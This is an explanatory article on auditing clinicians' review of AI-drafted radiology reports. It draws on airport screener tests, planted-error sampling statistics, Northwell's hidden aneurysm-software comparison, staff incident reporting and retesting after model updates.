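Screeners found 88% of the projected threats at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, but they might do worse with real ones. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images and judged about a third to be unrealistic or badly placed, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. On images of bags, these flaws were more common when the threat was easy to see. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

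It should be easy to plant an error in a draft, because changing "right" to "left" takes one word and leaves no visible trace. Omissions need more care, because the reviewer will notice if the hospital deletes the sentence about a nodule but leaves in the recommendation for a follow-up scan. The most realistic test errors are the model's own past mistakes that later scans, biopsies or audits exposed. A hospital can reuse those drafts with the original images, though the collection will contain few of the kinds of mistakes that usually go unnoticed.

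### Keeping planted errors away from patients

Hospitals should not plant errors in drafts for patients who are waiting for care, because a radiologist who misses one signs a false report about a real patient. Tests of airport screeners don't carry this risk, since a screener who misses a projected image of a gun lets through a bag with no gun in it.

A hospital could instead test reviewers in a separate session with old cases. This is safe, but the reviewers know they're being tested, and the test takes a long time if errors are as rare as in normal work. If 5% of drafts contain errors, a test with 200 errors needs 4,000 drafts, which would take about 178 hours at the 160 seconds per draft that Northwestern's radiologists took. Putting errors in half the drafts would save time, but reviewers would soon suspect every draft.

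The other option is a protected copy of the workflow. Old scans with invented names appear in the radiologist's normal worklist, and the software diverts the signed reports before they reach a patient's record. The drafts around the test cases are real work, so only the test cases take extra time, about nine hours in total for 200 planted errors. The main dangers are that a real patient waits behind a test case, or that a radiologist phones a ward about a patient who isn't there. The hospital can reduce these dangers by using non-urgent cases, stopping the test on busy nights and identifying each test case as soon as the radiologist signs it. Radiologists would then also learn immediately which errors they missed.

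This method would also work for patient messages, because a clinic can put an invented message in a shared inbox. It won't work for visit notes, since a physician would recognise that the visit never happened. Testing how physicians review notes probably requires simulated consultations.

At least one clinical trial was designed to show radiologists deliberately poor AI results. The protocol *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* describes a working model that identified 93% of patients with a brain aneurysm in validation, and a sham version that identified 2%. Both had a specificity of about 80%, so the sham acts as a kind of placebo, with a similar number of false alarms but almost no useful marks. Both models display their results on a separate platform, so the sham doesn't put false text into a report. It still carries some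 risk, because the Nottingham readers found fewer cancers when the software failed to mark them.

Staff should know in advance that the hospital will run tests, who will see individual results and what happens to anyone who scores badly. They don't need to know which cases are tests. A secret programme might measure normal behaviour more accurately, but staff who discovered it would have good reason to distrust the hospital's other safety work.

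Reviewers who know that any draft might be a test will probably check more carefully. This benefits real patients in a permanent programme, but it inflates the results of a one-week audit, since reviewers may relax again the following week. If reviewers suddenly correct many more real drafts when the test begins, the test has probably changed their behaviour.

### How many planted errors are enough?

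If reviewers correct a share c of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n)

For 120 corrections out of 200, the formula gives 60% plus or minus about seven points. It is less accurate for small samples, so the table uses a related method, the Wilson interval.

| Errors corrected | Catch rate | 95% interval | Harmful errors left per 1,000 drafts, if 50 are wrong |
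|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% | 11 to 31 |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% | 17 to 23 |

With 20 planted errors, a hospital can't tell whether its reviewers miss most errors or catch more than three quarters of them. With 200, the interval is about a third as wide. The last column uses the residual error formula.

Even 200 errors are too few to judge individuals. In a department of 25 radiologists, each would see eight. A radiologist who corrected five of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 86%, so a hospital that copied the airports and retrained everyone who scored below 60% would retrain some people who scored low by chance. The airport software can run all year and collect many more results for each screener.

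The errors should also differ from each other. If ten radiologists all review the same 20 errors, the hospital gets 200 answers about only 20 errors, and one unusually obvious error is counted ten times. The true uncertainty is then larger than the table shows.

### Rereading a random sample

Planted errors show only how well reviewers catch those particular errors. To measure how well they catch the model's own errors, the hospital can have a second clinician interpret a random sample of signed cases without seeing the draft or the signed report. A third clinician settles any differences. The hospital then checks which harmful errors were in the draft and whether they remain in the signed report.

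The sample must include cases in which the draft and the signed report agree, because an error the reviewer misses appears in both. The blinded panels in Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reviewed only cases with a reported finding, so they could not have discovered a fracture that both the draft and the original report left out.

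If 5% of drafts contain a harmful error, the hospital needs about 4,000 second readings to find 200 wrong drafts, which would take 210 hours at the speed of Northwestern's unaided radiologists. It can reduce the work by rereading every case in which the reviewer changed something important, plus a random sample of the rest, and giving each sampled case more weight in the calculation. Second readers also miss findings. Later scans and biopsies will reveal some of these, but only after months or years.

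### Northwell's hidden comparison

Before clinicians see any AI output, a hospital can run the software in the background and compare its results with the clinicians' normal reports. Northwell Health, a large US hospital network, tested Aidoc's software this way on 3,856 scans in the aneurysm study described earlier, published in September 2026. Specialists in brain imaging settled disagreements between the software and the reports.

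| Who reported an aneurysm | Confirmed | False |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | None counted |
| AI only | 55 | 46 |
| Radiologist only | 30 | About 11 |

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 84.6% for the AI and 71.8% for the radiologists. When the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the AI. The table's figures of 110 and 11 come from these percentages.

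The method saves specialists time because they had to review only about 142 disagreements instead of 3,856 scans. But the percentages are based only on the 195 aneurysms that somebody found. If the AI and the radiologists missed aneurysms independently, they would both have missed about 55 × 30 ÷ 110 = 15 more. The AI's sensitivity would then be 79% and the radiologists' 67%. The true number missed by both is probably higher than 15, because very small aneurysms are hard for both to see. Russo reports that the software and the radiologists agreed on more than 96% of scans, and any aneurysms that both missed are among those.

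The results also varied between departments. Among inpatients, the AI found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four additional aneurysms, and false alarms outnumbered true findings. A hospital with these results might reasonably use the software for inpatients but not for outpatients.

A study at Stony Brook University found a similar pattern with another product. According to AuntMinnie's *AANS*, 524 of 11,694 scans showed a confirmed aneurysm, and radiologists had detected 372 (71%). The software found 150 that were not in the reports but missed 63 that the radiologists had found. The radiologists' sensitivity was almost the same as at Northwell, so the number of aneurysms missed at Northwell is probably not unusual.

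Running the software with its output hidden from clinicians gives a hospital the error rates of the software and of its unaided clinicians, but it can't show how the clinicians will behave once they see the output. At Northwell, radiologists will have to catch errors like the 30 missed aneurysms and 46 false alarms once they can see the software's results. To find out whether they do, the hospital could keep hiding the results for a small random share of scans and have specialists reread scans from both that group and the group with visible results.

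A study of software for pulmonary embolism came closer to testing this, since the radiologists were apparently "AI-informed". The trade outlet DOTmed reports that specialists sided with the radiologists in 88.7% of disagreements with the AI. They sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where only the AI flagged an embolism, and in 89.8% of cases where only the radiologist reported one.

So these radiologists were usually right when they overrode the AI, but their catch rate depends on how many AI errors they accepted. If they correctly overrode 90 errors and accepted another 10, their catch rate would be 90%. If they accepted another 90 instead, it would be 50%, even though the share of overrides that were right would be the same.

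The two studies also show why a hospital shouldn't set the same target for how often clinicians override every AI product. In Northwell's aneurysm study, radiologists were right in only about 54% of their disagreements with the software. A radiologist who always overrode the software would do well with the embolism product but poorly with the aneurysm product.

### Safety reports from staff

Audits are occasional, so hospitals also need a way for staff to report problems as they happen. AHRQ suggests that hospitals add AI categories to their incident reporting systems, define what counts as an AI-related safety event and train risk managers to recognise how AI can contribute to harm. A definition that includes near misses would give the hospital much more to learn from. Staff may not otherwise think to report a wrong draft that a physician corrected before signing, because it harmed nobody.

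Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so staff can indicate that AI was involved, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Duke also has an inbox for problems unrelated to safety, and clinicians who know about AI help investigate some reports. MedStar Health has a similar reporting option, but Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, calls it "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI caused the problem they noticed.

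The number of error reports is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose two departments each receive 100 harmful draft errors a month, and clinicians report one in ten of the errors they catch. The careful department catches 80 errors and files eight reports, while the careless one catches 20 and files two. A manager who wants fewer reports would praise the careless department. Reports are better for discovering new kinds of errors, which the hospital can then plant in its tests. MedStar plans to test its AI tools regularly, modeling the tests on Leapfrog's evaluation of clinical decision support software.

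Hospitals could learn more by pooling their results in a shared registry, because a rare error may appear only once or twice in each hospital. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2016 that airports in the airport programme had not sent all their projection results to the national database, because software was incompatible and uploads were not automatic. The missing results limited what the security agency could do with the data. A hospital registry should therefore collect drafts, signed versions and model version numbers automatically.

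### Checking again after an update

A new version of the model can change both the errors in the drafts and how carefully people review them. AHRQ advises hospitals to ask vendors to be open about updates and to compare a product's performance in use with the vendor's figures. A hospital can also run the new version in the background on recent cases, as Northwell did, and look for findings that the old version reported and the new one misses.

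After the hospital switches to a new model, it should test the reviewers again. Suppose radiologists changed 30% of drafts before the switch and change 20% after it. If they still catch 60% of planted errors, the new model is probably better. If they catch only 40%, they are probably checking less. The hospital needs roughly 100 planted errors before the switch and 100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. For a fall from 60% to 50%, it needs nearly 400 each time.

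These comparisons require equally difficult errors in both periods, so the hospital should keep part of its test set the same. The rest should change to match the errors the current model makes. If the new version rarely confuses left and right but omits more nodules, a test full of wrong-side errors will measure how well reviewers catch mistakes they now rarely see.
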